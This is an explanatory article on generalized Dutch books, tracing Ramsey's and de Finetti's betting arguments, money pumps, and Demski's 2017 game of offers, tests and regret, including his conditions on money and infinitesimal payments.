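# Generalized Dutch books: how offered trades and a test can guarantee a loss

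## Dutch books, money pumps and why they were combined

A generalized Dutch book is a strategy a bookie can use to exploit an agent's preferences. The bookie offers trades, which the agent accepts or refuses according to its preferences. The bookie then tests whether certain propositions are true and pays out any bets that depend on the answers. The strategy is a generalized Dutch book if the agent never gets an outcome it prefers to what it would have had by refusing every trade, and in at least one case gets an outcome it considers worse.

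Abram Demski introduced the term "generalized Dutch book" in a 2017 post, *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, for a family of arguments. The family includes two older arguments, the Dutch book, which targets inconsistent betting prices, and the money pump, which targets circular preferences. Both derive a guaranteed loss from attitudes the agent already has and treat the loss as a sign that something is wrong with those attitudes. Philosophers still dispute how much the loss proves.

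### The price of a ticket

A proposition is a claim that is either true or false, such as "it will rain tomorrow". New propositions can be built from others using "and", "or" and "not". Those that are true in every case, such as "it will rain tomorrow or it will not", are called tautologies.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and an agent regards $0.60 as its fair price. The agent is then equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price, and if it sells, it owes the buyer $1 if it rains. The Dutch book argument treats 0.60 as the agent's degree of belief in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general form as a bet with a stake *S* and a price *qS*. The buyer gains *S* − *qS* if the proposition is true and loses *qS* if it is false, and *q* is the agent's "betting quotient". With a stake of $1, the quotient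 is the price of the ticket in dollars.

Degrees of belief behave like probabilities if none is negative, every tautology gets the value 1, and the value of "*A* or *B*" is the value of *A* plus the value of *B* whenever *A* and *B* cannot both be true.

### A Dutch book on the weather

Suppose the agent's price is $0.60 for the rain ticket and also $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not rain. The bookie sells the agent both tickets.

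| Weather | Rain ticket pays | No-rain ticket pays | Cost of both | Agent's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $1.00 | $0.00 | $1.20 | −$0.20 |
| No rain | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.20 | −$0.20 |

The agent has paid $1.20 for a guaranteed $1, though neither purchase looked bad at the time. By its own figures, the rain ticket offers a 0.6 chance of gaining $0.40 and a 0.4 chance of losing $0.60, so the expected gain is $0.24 − $0.24 = $0. The same calculation holds for the other ticket. But "rain or no rain" is a tautology and should have the value 1, so the two prices should add up to $1, not $1.20.

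If both prices had been too low, say $0.40 each, the bookie would instead have bought the two tickets from the agent for $0.80 and collected $1. In both cases, the bookie needs to know only the agent's prices, not the weather forecast.

There is a similar recipe for each of the three conditions. The Dutch book theorem states that whenever a set of betting quotients breaks the laws of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss to one side. This alone would be little reason to obey the laws, since agents who obeyed them might be just as exposed. The converse theorem, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, shows that if the quotients obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss.

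The idea goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey's essay *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death. Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the odds at which the person would bet. He remarked in passing that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could have "a book made against him by a cunning better". Scholars have argued ever since about what he meant the remark to show.

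The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the argument much of its modern vocabulary in 1937. He identified degrees of belief with betting quotients, and called them coherent if no Dutch book was possible against them and incoherent otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both men understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. This is a stronger criticism than saying that someone is likely to lose money, and it applies even if no bookie ever offers the bets.

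### A money pump with three job offers

The money pump starts from an agent's rankings instead of prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines strict preference and indifference using a single relation, *A* ⪯ *B*, which means that the agent finds *B* at least as desirable as *A*. The agent strictly prefers *B* to *A*, written *A* ≺ *B*, if *A* ⪯ *B* holds and *B* ⪯ *A* does not. It is indifferent between them, written *A* ~ *B*, if both hold. Preferences are transitive if *A* ⪯ *C* holds whenever *A* ⪯ *B* and *B* ⪯ *C* do.

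*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example with dollar amounts. An academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year (*A*), but could instead take an associate professorship at $5,500 (*B*) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (*C*). The academic prefers *A* to *B*, because the extra prestige outweighs a slightly lower salary, and prefers *B* to *C* for the same reason. But the academic prefers *C* to *A*, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in prestige. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each change of contract.

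| Trade | Academic gives up | Academic receives | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *A* and $20 | *C* | $20 |
| 2 | *C* and $20 | *B* | $40 |
| 3 | *B* and $20 | *A* | $60 |

After three trades, each for an offer the academic prefers to the previous one, the academic holds the original offer and is $60 poorer. The academic's preferences have not changed, so the dean can repeat the trades.

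Only one preference in the circle needs to be strict. Suppose the academic were indifferent between *A* and *B* and between *B* and *C*, but strictly preferred *A* to *C*. The dean could swap *A* for *B* and *B* for *C* without charge, then charge $20 to swap *C* back for *A*. This works if the academic accepts the free swaps and will pay something to have *A* instead of *C*. For this reason, writers usually present the money pump as an argument for transitivity in general, with circular strict preferences as the most vivid case.

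Gustafsson sets the story in 1955, when Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an early argument of this kind. The requirements for such arguments have since become stricter. On Gustafsson's definition, a money-pump argument must show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance exactly which choices it would face. The simple version in the table does not meet this definition, because an academic who saw the third trade coming could refuse the second.

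In the money pump, the academic's loss is complete when the third trade closes, whatever is true about the rest of the world. In the Dutch book, the agent holds two tickets that look fair, and the loss comes only when someone checks the weather and pays out on the winning ticket. A full theory of rational choice has to cover both, because the money pump concerns how an agent ranks things and the Dutch book concerns how confident the agent is.

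### What each argument borrows

The standard full theory is expected utility theory. It assigns each possible outcome *o* a probability *p*(*o*) and a utility *u*(*o*), a number for how much the agent wants that outcome. Under the theory, the agent should choose the option with the highest sum of *p*(*o*) × *u*(*o*). Defending the theory requires arguing both that an agent's uncertainty should take the form of probabilities and that the agent should rank uncertain options by this sum.

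The Dutch book argument supports the claim about probabilities, but it uses the claim about ranking to do so. Why should an agent that is 60 per cent confident of rain think $0.60 a fair price for the ticket? Because 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $0 = $0.60, which is to say, because it values a bet at its expected payoff. An agent need not do that. Imagine a cautious one that thinks rain exactly as likely as not but dislikes gambling, and so will pay at most $0.45 for either ticket. If its prices were its beliefs, the beliefs would add up to 0.90 and break the laws of probability. Its actual opinion, half and half, breaks nothing. (Nor could a bookie exploit it in the usual way, since it would refuse to sell those tickets at $0.45.)

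The best-known argument for ranking by expected utility has the opposite gap. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published it in 1944, and its raw material is lotteries whose chances are part of their description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam as a place for a holiday. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries fit some such scale if they satisfy four conditions:

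- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity, as above.
- Independence: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves the preference as it was.
- Continuity: if *A* beats *B* and *B* beats *C*, then some gamble between *A* and *C* beats *B*, and some other gamble between them falls short of it.

The 3/4 chance is given as part of the lottery. The theorem does not explain why a person should assign any probability to rain tomorrow when no chances are stated.

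The money-pump argument for expected utility assumes probabilities, and the Dutch book argument for probabilities assumes expected utility, so someone who doubts both assumptions can reject both arguments. More money pumps of the same kind would not solve this problem. Gustafsson offers money-pump arguments for the first three von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and what he describes as almost one for continuity. But he defines a prospect as a probability distribution over outcomes, so even if all of these arguments succeeded, they would not give a sceptic a reason to accept probabilities.

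Other theorists had already avoided the circularity by a different method. Besides the remark about the cunning better, Ramsey's essay contains a set of conditions on choice that jointly imply the laws of probability. The statistician Leonard Savage went further in the 1950s. Gaifman and Liu summarize his system in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*. It starts from states of the world, consequences, and acts that assign a consequence to each state. If an agent's preferences over acts satisfy certain postulates, those preferences fix both a probability for the states and a utility for the consequences. The result therefore depends on the postulates. An agent that violates one of them may strike us as odd, but Savage did not show in each case that it would lose anything. Theories of this type also include some conditions mainly because the proof needs them, which decision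 theorists call structural. One example is the assumption that the agent's beliefs already include something like a supply of fair coins against which to measure everything else.

### Demski's proposal

Demski published two posts on the problem in 2017. In the first, he ranked the conditions in the main theories by the kind of support they have. He put conditions whose violation leads to a loss first, intuitively attractive principles second, and structural assumptions last. He then asked whether losses could support more of these conditions. In the second post, he defined a single game in which a bookie may both offer trades, as the dean does, and test propositions, as settling a bet requires. He tried to derive probability and expected utility together from the requirement that no bookie can win.

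Demski knew of no complete justification of this sort, though he suspected one might exist. The closest he could name was a post by Stuart Armstrong, which showed that immunity to a generalized money pump is equivalent to the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions without continuity.

Demski wanted to recover the classical theory and then relax its assumptions to cover reasoners with limited processing power. Classical theories don't suit such reasoners because they assume logical omniscience, meaning that the agent has already done every relevant calculation. For example, a ticket might pay $1 if a certain 200-digit number is prime. A strict reading of the laws of probability permits only a price of $0 or $1, because the answer is mathematically necessary. But a person with no time to do the calculation may have good reason to name a price in between. A weakened ban on Dutch books had already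 yielded a theory of probability for limited reasoners, and Demski hoped that a ban covering choice as well could be weakened in the same way. He did not promise a sequel, but *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) begins from the same complaint about logical omniscience.

### Preferences over propositions

To put trades and tests into one game, Demski needed beliefs and preferences to be about the same things. In Savage's system, the agent has beliefs about states but preferences about acts. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had removed this division in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent has preferences directly over propositions. Preferring *A* to *B* roughly means finding it better news that *A* is true than that *B* is true. The agent's own actions are also propositions, which it can make true.

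Suppose a job applicant would value the news of a post in Paris at 10 and the news of a post in Rome at 4. The applicant gives Paris a probability of 0.3 and Rome 0.1, and cannot get both. A letter then reveals only that the applicant has got one of the two. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of this news is the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities: (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 4) ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 8.5. The result is closer to 10 than to 4 because Paris was more likely. The calculation uses both probability and desirability, and both are assigned to the same propositions.

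The options in such a comparison may overlap. Demski asks, for example, whether one would rather be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, where the second proposition implies the first. An agent in his game holds a proposition it takes to be true, some money and some tickets, and the bookie can offer to exchange any of the three. The applicant might begin with no particular fact, which Demski represents by the tautology ⊤, and pay $5 to hold "I have a post in Paris or Rome" instead. If the bookie then tests "I have the post in Paris", the applicant ends up with the post in either Paris or Rome, and $5 less.

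## The rules of the game: holdings, offers, tests and regret

In the first round of Demski's game, the bookie gives the agent something to hold. In each later round, the bookie either makes an offer or tests a proposition, and it may stop after any round.

The agent has very little to do. It cannot propose a trade, ask for a test or hold out for a better offer.

### What the agent holds

A contract, written [*A*, *m*], is a ticket that pays *m* if *A* turns out true and nothing otherwise. The $1 rain ticket from the weather example is [rain, $1]. The amount *m* can be negative. An agent that holds [rain, −$1] must pay $1 if it rains, as would someone who had sold a $1 rain ticket.

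A prospect (*A*, *m*, *c*) is everything the agent holds at one time: a proposition *A* that it takes as true, an amount of money *m*, and a collection of contracts *c*. An agent that takes no particular fact as true and has just bought a rain ticket for $0.60 holds (⊤, −$0.60, {[rain, $1]}). The money is a running balance, so a negative figure means the agent has paid out more than it has received. An empty collection is written ∅.

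The collection may contain several copies of the same ticket. Demski also allows fractional and negative numbers of tickets because one of his proofs requires them, though he considers this an unfortunate complication.

Holding a proposition is the strangest part of the set-up. To really trade in "I have a post in Paris", a bookie would need the power to make it true, and *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* describes no such power. Demski treats the offers as hypothetical questions about what the agent would prefer to have, and calls the money and contracts "totally imaginary objects" added to the propositions the agent already understands.

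Given any set of options, the agent must pick at least one, and it picks more than one if it is indifferent between its favourites. It can't answer that the options are incomparable. The rules therefore include completeness, which von Neumann and Morgenstern listed as a condition on preferences, so no bookie has to enforce it. Demski thought this rule was justified well enough by the fact that an agent has to make some choice, but he acknowledged that it left him without a money-pump argument for completeness.

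### Offers

An offer is a set of prospects from which the agent chooses, and the set must include the prospect the agent already holds. Without this rule, the bookie could present (⊤, −$10, ∅) as the only option, and every agent, however sensible, would lose $10, so the game would prove nothing. With the rule, an agent that declines every trade still has its starting prospect when the offers end. Gustafsson's definition of a money pump has a similar feature, since his agent pays for something it could have kept for free.

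Some versions of the Dutch book argument give the agent less freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "forced betting" situations, in which the agent has to announce its prices and an opponent then decides the size of each bet and which side the agent takes. Demski's agent announces no prices and can keep its current holding, but only if it ranks that holding at least as high as the alternatives. It cannot decline a trade it likes, even if it suspects that the series of trades will lead to a loss. Critics of money pumps have emphasized this restriction.

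Only the agent's current holding has to stay available. The bookie may withdraw everything else it has offered, including what the agent held two rounds ago. In a comment under his post, Demski contrasted this with a theory by John Quiggin in which all earlier offers stay open. Under Quiggin's rule, the academic in the corrupt dean's office would have four options at the third trade: the full professorship at no charge, the assistant professorship for $20 in fees, the associate professorship for $40, and the full professorship again for $60. An academic who likes money would not pay $60 for a professorship available at no charge.

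Demski accepted that Quiggin's rule blocks the money-pump argument for transitivity. Quiggin's agents can use different utility functions for different menus, but must use the same one whenever the best achievable outcome is the same. The case for transitivity in Demski's game therefore depends partly on the bookie being allowed to withdraw old offers.

When the agent is indifferent between several prospects, the bookie decides which one it takes. For example, the agent that prices both the rain ticket and the no-rain ticket at $0.60 is indifferent to buying either one at that price. If it tossed a coin over each purchase, it would end up with both tickets only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the bookie's plan would fail. Demski did not want an agent to count as immune just because it sometimes escapes by luck, so he let the bookie choose. He described this rule as a convenience, and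 in this example the bookie could do without it by charging $0.59 for each ticket. The agent would gladly pay that, and the bookie would still collect $1.18 for a pair of tickets that is certain to pay $1.

### Tests

In a test, the bookie finds out whether some proposition is true, and the answer becomes part of what the agent holds. If the agent holds *A* and the bookie tests *B*, the agent then holds either "*A* and *B*" or "*A* and not *B*". The agent can never hold a contradiction, so some tests have only one possible answer. If the job applicant holds "I have a post in Paris", a test of "I have a post in Paris or Rome" can only come out true.

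A ticket pays after a test if the proposition the agent then holds entails the proposition on the ticket. This condition is a reconstruction from Demski's examples and proofs. Suppose the agent has a ticket on "rain or snow", and the bookie tests "rain". If it rains, the ticket pays, even though the bookie never tested "rain or snow" itself. A ticket on "rain and wind" would not pay yet, but it would pay if a second test showed that it was windy. The payment is added to the agent's money, and the ticket is removed from the collection.

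The proofs also need a rule for losing tickets. Once the agent knows that it will not rain, a rain ticket can never pay out, and Demski's calculations give it no further value. The simplest way to get this result is to remove losing tickets as well. Otherwise, an agent that disliked rain tickets might be pleased to have got rid of one even after the ticket had lost.

All offers come before all tests, so the bookie cannot make an offer that depends on a test result. Demski thought this restriction was only a simplification. Arguments about how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something require offers made after a test, and they raise problems of their own.

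A play-out is one complete run of the game, with the bookie's strategy fixed and a definite answer to every test. A strategy with no tests has one play-out, and a strategy that tests only "rain" has two. If the bookie tests both "the applicant has the Paris post" and "the applicant has the Rome post", and the applicant cannot have both, there are three play-outs: Paris, Rome or neither.

The bookie does not choose the answers and knows no more about them than the agent does. In his survey of Dutch book arguments, the philosopher Alan Hájek points out that extra knowledge would not help the bookie guarantee that the agent loses. A bookie that knew tomorrow's weather could take money from almost anyone, but only with bets that would have lost the bookie money if the weather had been different. The bookie does not have to be clever or hostile either, because what counts against the agent is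 that a suitable strategy exists. A kind or foolish bookie might stumble on the same bets, and the agent would lose just as surely.

### A book against a negative price

The simplest generalized Dutch book that needs a test is against an agent with a negative price for a ticket. Suppose the agent values [*A*, $1] at −$0.10. It then counts owning the ticket as a 10-cent loss, even though the ticket can only bring it money.

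The bookie starts the agent with the ticket, so the agent holds (⊤, $0, {[*A*, $1]}). The bookie then offers to take the ticket away for a fee of $0.05, which would leave the agent with (⊤, −$0.05, ∅). The agent values keeping the ticket at −$0.10 and giving it up at −$0.05, so it strictly prefers to give the ticket up and pays the fee. (Demski assumes that money is divisible enough for such a fee to exist whenever a preference is strict.) The bookie then tests *A*.

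| Result of the test | What the agent holds | What it would have held with the ticket | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* is false | (not *A*, −$0.05, ∅) | (not *A*, $0, ∅) | −$0.05 |
| *A* is true | (*A*, −$0.05, ∅) | (*A*, $1, ∅) | −$1.05 |

The agent's balance is −$0.05 in both cases. If *A* is true, it has also missed the $1 that the ticket would have paid.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the traditional version of this book, in which the agent sells the bookie a ticket at the agent's own price. That price is −$0.10, so the agent pays the bookie $0.10 to take the ticket and still owes $1 if *A* is true. It loses $0.10 if *A* is false and $1.10 if *A* is true. Demski's agent loses $0.05 less in each case because his bookie charges $0.05 instead of $0.10, so that the agent wants the trade rather than being merely willing to make it. Demski's agent also never owes anything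 on *A*, because it gives up a ticket it already has.

Suppose the bookie had taken the $0.05 without testing *A*. The agent would then hold (⊤, −$0.05, ∅) instead of (⊤, $0, {[*A*, $1]}), which is an improvement by its own ranking. The argument is supposed to use only the agent's valuations, so it doesn't matter that an onlooker might value a ticket that can only pay money at more than −$0.10.

The test removes this difficulty by settling the ticket. Once the bookie knows whether *A* is true, both sides of the comparison consist of the same proposition and an amount of money. Demski assumes that the agent prefers more money to less when everything else is equal, so the agent must rank −$0.05 below $0 or $1, depending on the result. Its peculiar opinion of the ticket no longer matters. A test of something unrelated, such as a coin toss, would leave the ticket on *A* unpaid, and the agent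 could still be glad to be rid of it.

The dean's money pump works without a test because it never involves a ticket.

### Regret when the proposition stays the same

In both examples, the agent holds the same proposition after the offers as it did before them. In such cases, Demski defines regret by comparing the agent's final prospect with what its starting prospect would have become after the same tests with the same answers. The agent has regret if the final prospect is no better by its own preferences, and strict regret if the final prospect is worse.

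Demski illustrates this with an agent that starts with (*A*, $0, ∅) and trades it for (*A*, −$10, {[*B*, $1]}). The agent has paid $10 for a ticket that can pay at most $1. The bookie tests *B*, which comes out true, and the agent finishes with (*A* and *B*, −$9, ∅). If it had declined the trade, the same test would have left it with (*A* and *B*, $0, ∅), so it strictly regrets the trade. If *B* had come out false, the trade would have left it $10 worse off instead of $9.

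The comparison keeps the answer about *B* fixed, which is reasonable if buying a ticket on *B* has no effect on whether *B* is true. The agent may also hold other propositions along the way, but only the last prospect before the tests counts. For example, the academic passes through two other jobs before returning to the full professorship.

"Regret" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary English. An agent that declines every offer technically has regret in every play-out, because it finishes with exactly what declining every offer would have left it. Its regret is never strict, though, and it has done nothing foolish.

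### Regret when a trade changes the proposition

This comparison fails if the agent has traded for a new fact. In Demski's second example, the agent again starts with (*A*, $0, ∅), but the bookie offers (*A* and *B*, −$1, ∅), which the agent prefers. The bookie then tests *B*, which can only come out true. The agent cannot complain that it might have had *B* without paying the dollar, because *B* is true as a result of the trade.

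If Demski had used the same comparison here, agents would regret every such purchase. The comparison would be between having "*A* and *B*" after paying a dollar and having "*A* and *B*" without paying it, so anyone who ever paid anything for a change in the facts would count as exploited.

Demski therefore requires more for trades that change the proposition. He compares the agent's final prospect with the results of taking the starting prospect through the same tests, under every logically possible combination of answers. The agent has regret only if its final prospect is no better than each of these results. In his example, the agent must find "*A* and *B*" at a cost of $1 no better than "*A* and *B*" for free, and no better than "*A* and not *B*" for free. The first condition always holds, since more money is better. The second holds only if having *B* is worth no more than a dollar to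 the agent.

Suppose the job applicant values the post in Paris at $10, the post in Rome at $4, and the news that it has one or the other at $8.50. It starts with "Paris or Rome" and pays $1 to hold "Paris" instead, which leaves it with something worth $9. If it had declined, it might have had Paris for free, worth $10, or Rome, worth $4. By the definition, it has no regret, because $9 is more than $4. It would have regret only if it paid at least $6 for the change, which it values at $1.50.

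A bookie could exploit an applicant with stranger values. If the applicant valued "Paris or Rome" at only $2, less than either city on its own, it would pay up to $8 to hold "Paris" instead. If the bookie charged $7, the applicant would be left with a net value of $3, which is worse than getting either city for free.

In decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, one action "superdominates" another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best and it is strictly better in at least one state of the world. When a trade changes the proposition, Demski's bookie likewise has to show that the worst result of declining is at least as good as the best result of trading. This test is demanding and ignores probabilities. If declining could have led to even one very bad result, the agent is cleared, however unlikely that result was. The definition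 therefore misses some bad trades, but when a trade does count as regretted, the agent cannot reply that the trade improved its chances.

Demski calls this kind of regret strict if the final prospect is "strictly less than any element" of the set of results, which could mean worse than all of them or worse than at least one. In one of his later proofs, he takes it to mean all. The choice of reading does not affect which agents meet his theory's standard. Suppose an agent ranks options by expected utility and gives every possibility a probability above zero. If no result of trading were better than any result of declining, and some result of trading were worse than some result of declining, the trade would have the lower expected utility, so the agent would not have made it.

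### Why the comparison is with declining

Demski called this definition "a bit clunky" and thought it would be more natural to compare the agent with agents that have different preferences. An agent would then have regret if, judged by its own preferences, it would have got a better result from the same bookie with different ones. A set of preferences would be irrational if it implied such regret.

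The proposed standard is too broad because a bookie can reward irrationality. Suppose a bookie offers a $1 rain ticket for $0.90 and then gives $100 to anyone who buys it. An agent that considers rain as likely as not declines the ticket, and the bookie offers nothing more. An agent that was almost certain of rain would have bought the ticket and finished at least $99.10 ahead. By the proposed standard, the first agent has strict regret, although all it did was refuse a bad bet. Agents that are almost certain of rain can have strict regret too, since a different bookie could give the $100 to those who decline. Whatever an agent's preferences, some bookie could reward the choices it doesn't make, so every agent would be open to a generalized Dutch book, and this would give no agent a reason to change its preferences.

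Comparing the agent with its own starting prospect avoids this. The agent that declined the rain ticket has what it started with, so it has no strict regret. The $100 is irrelevant because declining every offer would not have produced it.

This choice has a small drawback. Suppose a bookie gives an agent $10 and then takes back $9 through a circle of trades. The agent ends $1 ahead and has no regret, even though it paid $9 for nothing. But an agent with the same preferences would also make those trades without the gift, and would then strictly regret the result. One successful strategy is enough to show that an agent can be exploited, so it does not matter that others fail.

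At the end of the post, Demski said that the definition of regret and his assumptions about money were among the parts of the construction that still made him uneasy. He had no particular error in mind, but he worried that the set-up might be too contrived and that slightly different definitions might have led to a significantly different theory. Quiggin's rule about earlier offers suggests that some different definitions would have done so.

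### Regret in every play-out

A bookie's strategy is a generalized Dutch book if the agent has regret in every play-out and strict regret in at least one.

If the agent comes out ahead in even one play-out, there is no Dutch book. For example, an agent that pays $0.60 for a single rain ticket comes out ahead when it rains, so the bookie has only made an ordinary bet.

Demski's definition does not require the agent to lose in every play-out. The Dutch book on the weather and the book against a negative price exceed this standard, because they leave the agent worse off whatever the test results, but the definition also covers strategies in which the agent usually breaks even. Hájek calls such a set of bets a "semi-Dutch book", in which the agent at best breaks even and loses in at least one possible outcome. He traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Abner Shimony. An ordinary Dutch book shows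 that the agent has chosen a strictly dominated option, which is worse than some alternative in every case, while a semi-Dutch book shows only that the option is weakly dominated, meaning that it is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse.

For example, suppose an agent holds a ticket that pays $1 if a tossed coin lands on its edge. The agent gives this outcome a probability of zero, so it values the ticket at $0. The bookie offers to take the ticket and give nothing in return. The agent is indifferent, so the bookie chooses the trade and then tests whether the coin landed on its edge. If it did, the agent is $1 worse off; otherwise, the agent has lost nothing. This strategy is a generalized Dutch book, even though the agent will almost certainly lose nothing.

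The bookie in this example can exploit the agent only because the rules let the bookie decide when the agent is indifferent. If the agent could decide, it could keep the ticket. The bookie cannot charge the agent for taking the ticket away, because the agent would rather keep a ticket it considers worthless than pay to lose it. Nor can the bookie pay the agent a cent to accept the trade, because the agent would then be a cent ahead whenever the coin landed on heads or tails.

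## From a strict preference to a payment

The corrupt dean makes money because the academic will pay for any contract it strictly prefers to its current one. But preferring something is different from being willing to pay for it. The academic could prefer the associate professorship to the assistant professorship and still refuse to pay $20, or even a cent, to switch.

Stuart Armstrong's post *Money pumping* (2009), which Demski named as the closest thing to his own project, doesn't address this difference. Armstrong charges the agent "a tiny amount" for a trade it strictly prefers, but doesn't list among his assumptions that such an amount exists.

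Suppose a hotel guest cares about money first and uses the view only to break ties. Between rooms at the same price, the guest prefers the sea to the garden, the garden to the courtyard, and the courtyard to the sea. The guest will keep changing rooms for free but will never pay even a cent to do so, because a cent matters more to the guest than any view. These preferences are as circular as the academic's, but the hotel can't make any money from them.

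### Paying without cash

Gustafsson states the missing assumption in *Money-Pump Arguments* without mentioning money. He defines a "souring" of a prospect as one that is exactly the same except that it is certain to be worse in some respect the agent cares about. Under his principle, Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, an agent that strictly prefers *X* to *Y* also strictly prefers some souring of *X* to *Y*. The agent therefore prefers *X* by some margin, and an exploiter can take part of that margin as a fee. An agent that avoids money pumps by preferring never to pay for anything violates this principle.

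Gustafsson sees no special link between money and rationality. If someone doesn't care about having more money, there is nothing irrational about giving it away. The agent only has to give up something they would rather keep. The hotel guest won't pay a cent for the sea view, but may well prefer a sea view through a slightly dirty window to a garden view through a clean one. If so, the hotel can take the guest through the cycle of trades and back to the original room, now with a slightly dirty window.

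The principle still excludes some agents that don't seem irrational. Suppose an agent cares only about whole cents, and *X* is worth exactly one cent more to it than *Y*. Taking a cent away from *X* makes the two equal, and there is no smaller fee. For such cases, Gustafsson suggests charging a chance of a loss, such as a cent if a coin lands heads. The exploiter then gets paid only some of the time, but risks nothing. The agent loses a cent on heads and breaks even on tails, which would be enough for Demski's definition because it requires strict regret in only one play-out.

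### Eight conditions on money

In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski uses one currency for all fees and places eight conditions on how the agent chooses when money and contracts are involved.

- The agent chooses at least one of the prospects on offer, and nothing else. It therefore cannot stall the bookie.
- If there is no money and there are no contracts, the agent chooses as it already would between the propositions. This connects the game to preferences the agent had beforehand.
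- If everything else is equal, the agent prefers more money to less. This is why paying a fee for nothing leads to strict regret.
- Adding the same sum to every prospect on offer doesn't change the choice. If the agent would pay a fee with a balance of $0, it would also pay it with a balance of −$500, so the bookie can repeat a profitable circle.
- If several prospects tie for first place, subtracting any sum from one of them removes it from the tie. A bookie can therefore use a cent to break a tie.
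- If the agent prefers some prospects to the rest, there is a sum small enough to subtract from the preferred ones without changing the choice. As Demski puts it, "a strict preference implies a preference we're willing to pay for". Most of his books rely on this condition.
- There is also a sum large enough to reverse the choice. Demski's argument for expected utility needs this, because it uses sums above and below the value of each proposition.
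- The agent values each contract independently of its other contracts and its money, a much-criticized assumption that matters only for books with tickets.

The condition about adding the same sum to every prospect is not very realistic. A job applicant with $200 in the bank might pay at most $50 for a job in Paris instead of Rome, but might pay thousands after an inheritance. Demski's agent would pay the same amount however much money it had.

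### A good that outranks money

Suppose an agent ranks staying alive above any amount of money. It will pay to stay alive, which fits the assumption that a strict preference has a price. But if the currency is ordinary dollars, the ranking violates the condition that a large enough sum can reverse any choice. The assumption about small fees fails for the hotel guest, who puts money above everything else. A bookie therefore needs a currency that the agent considers less important than whatever it is choosing between.

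In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson's example of an extreme ranking is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second candy bar. Such a person violates continuity, the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition about gambles.

Gustafsson gives an argument against this person that he describes as almost a money-pump argument. Suppose the person has two candy bars and a one-in-a-million chance of sudden death. They would give up a crumb of candy to remove the risk, and they would give up the same crumb if the risk were one in a billion or smaller. An exploiter can therefore take the crumb and almost certainly give nothing in return. Gustafsson accepts that the principle behind this argument may be less plausible than the ban on ordinary money pumps. The scheme is not a generalized Dutch book, because in the play-out where the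 person would otherwise have died, they are glad to have given up the crumb.

Demski allows rankings like this one. Suppose one candy bar has utility 0, two candy bars have utility 1, and death has utility −*D*. If the person maximizes expected utility but refuses a one-in-a-million risk of death for the second bar, then 0.999999 × 1 − 0.000001 × *D* must be less than 0, so *D* must be greater than 999,999. For a one-in-a-billion risk, *D* must be greater than 999,999,999. Since the person refuses every such risk, however small, *D* must be greater than every ordinary number.

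### Infinitesimal payments

Demski therefore allows money to come from any ordered field, which is a collection of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, divide by anything except zero, and compare sizes, all by the usual rules. Fractions and real numbers both form ordered fields. Whole numbers of cents do not, because dividing one cent by two does not give a whole number of cents.

Some ordered fields also contain infinitesimals. An infinitesimal ε is greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction, so even a million times ε dollars is less than a cent. Because fields allow division, such a field contains 1/ε, which is greater than every whole number. Setting *D* = 1/ε gives the candy-bar eater a consistent set of utilities.

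Similarly, if money can come in infinitesimal amounts, the hotel guest could refuse to pay one cent for the sea view but still pay an infinitesimal ε dollars.

Demski's Lemma 1 states that any preferences over propositions, however strange, can be extended to money and contracts in a way that satisfies all eight conditions. He proves this by constructing an extension. In his construction, a sum of money can have an infinite part and a remainder. For example, 2/ε + 7 − 3ε has the infinite part 2/ε and the remainder 7 − 3ε. The agent chooses in three steps:

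1. It discards every prospect whose infinite part is smaller than the largest on offer.
2. Among the rest, it keeps the prospects whose propositions it would have chosen if there had been no money.
3. If several remain, it takes those with the largest remainder.

Suppose the agent prefers Paris to Rome.

| First prospect | Second prospect | Choice | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, −$1,000,000 | Rome, $1,000,000 | Paris | 2 |
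| Paris, $0 | Rome, 1/ε dollars | Rome | 1 |
| Paris, $3 | Paris, $3 + ε | Paris, $3 + ε | 3 |

In this construction, the agent would pay any finite sum for a proposition it prefers, and an infinite sum can reverse any preference. It would give up a million dollars for a city it only slightly prefers, which is absurdly extravagant. But Demski doesn't claim that real agents are like this, and he thinks ordinary real-valued money would represent most of the usual agents better. He wanted to make sure that his assumptions about money didn't rule out any preferences over propositions in advance. The academic's circular ranking, for example, can be extended to cover money in the same way as a sensible one, so if a bookie exploits the academic, the conditions on money did not create the circle.

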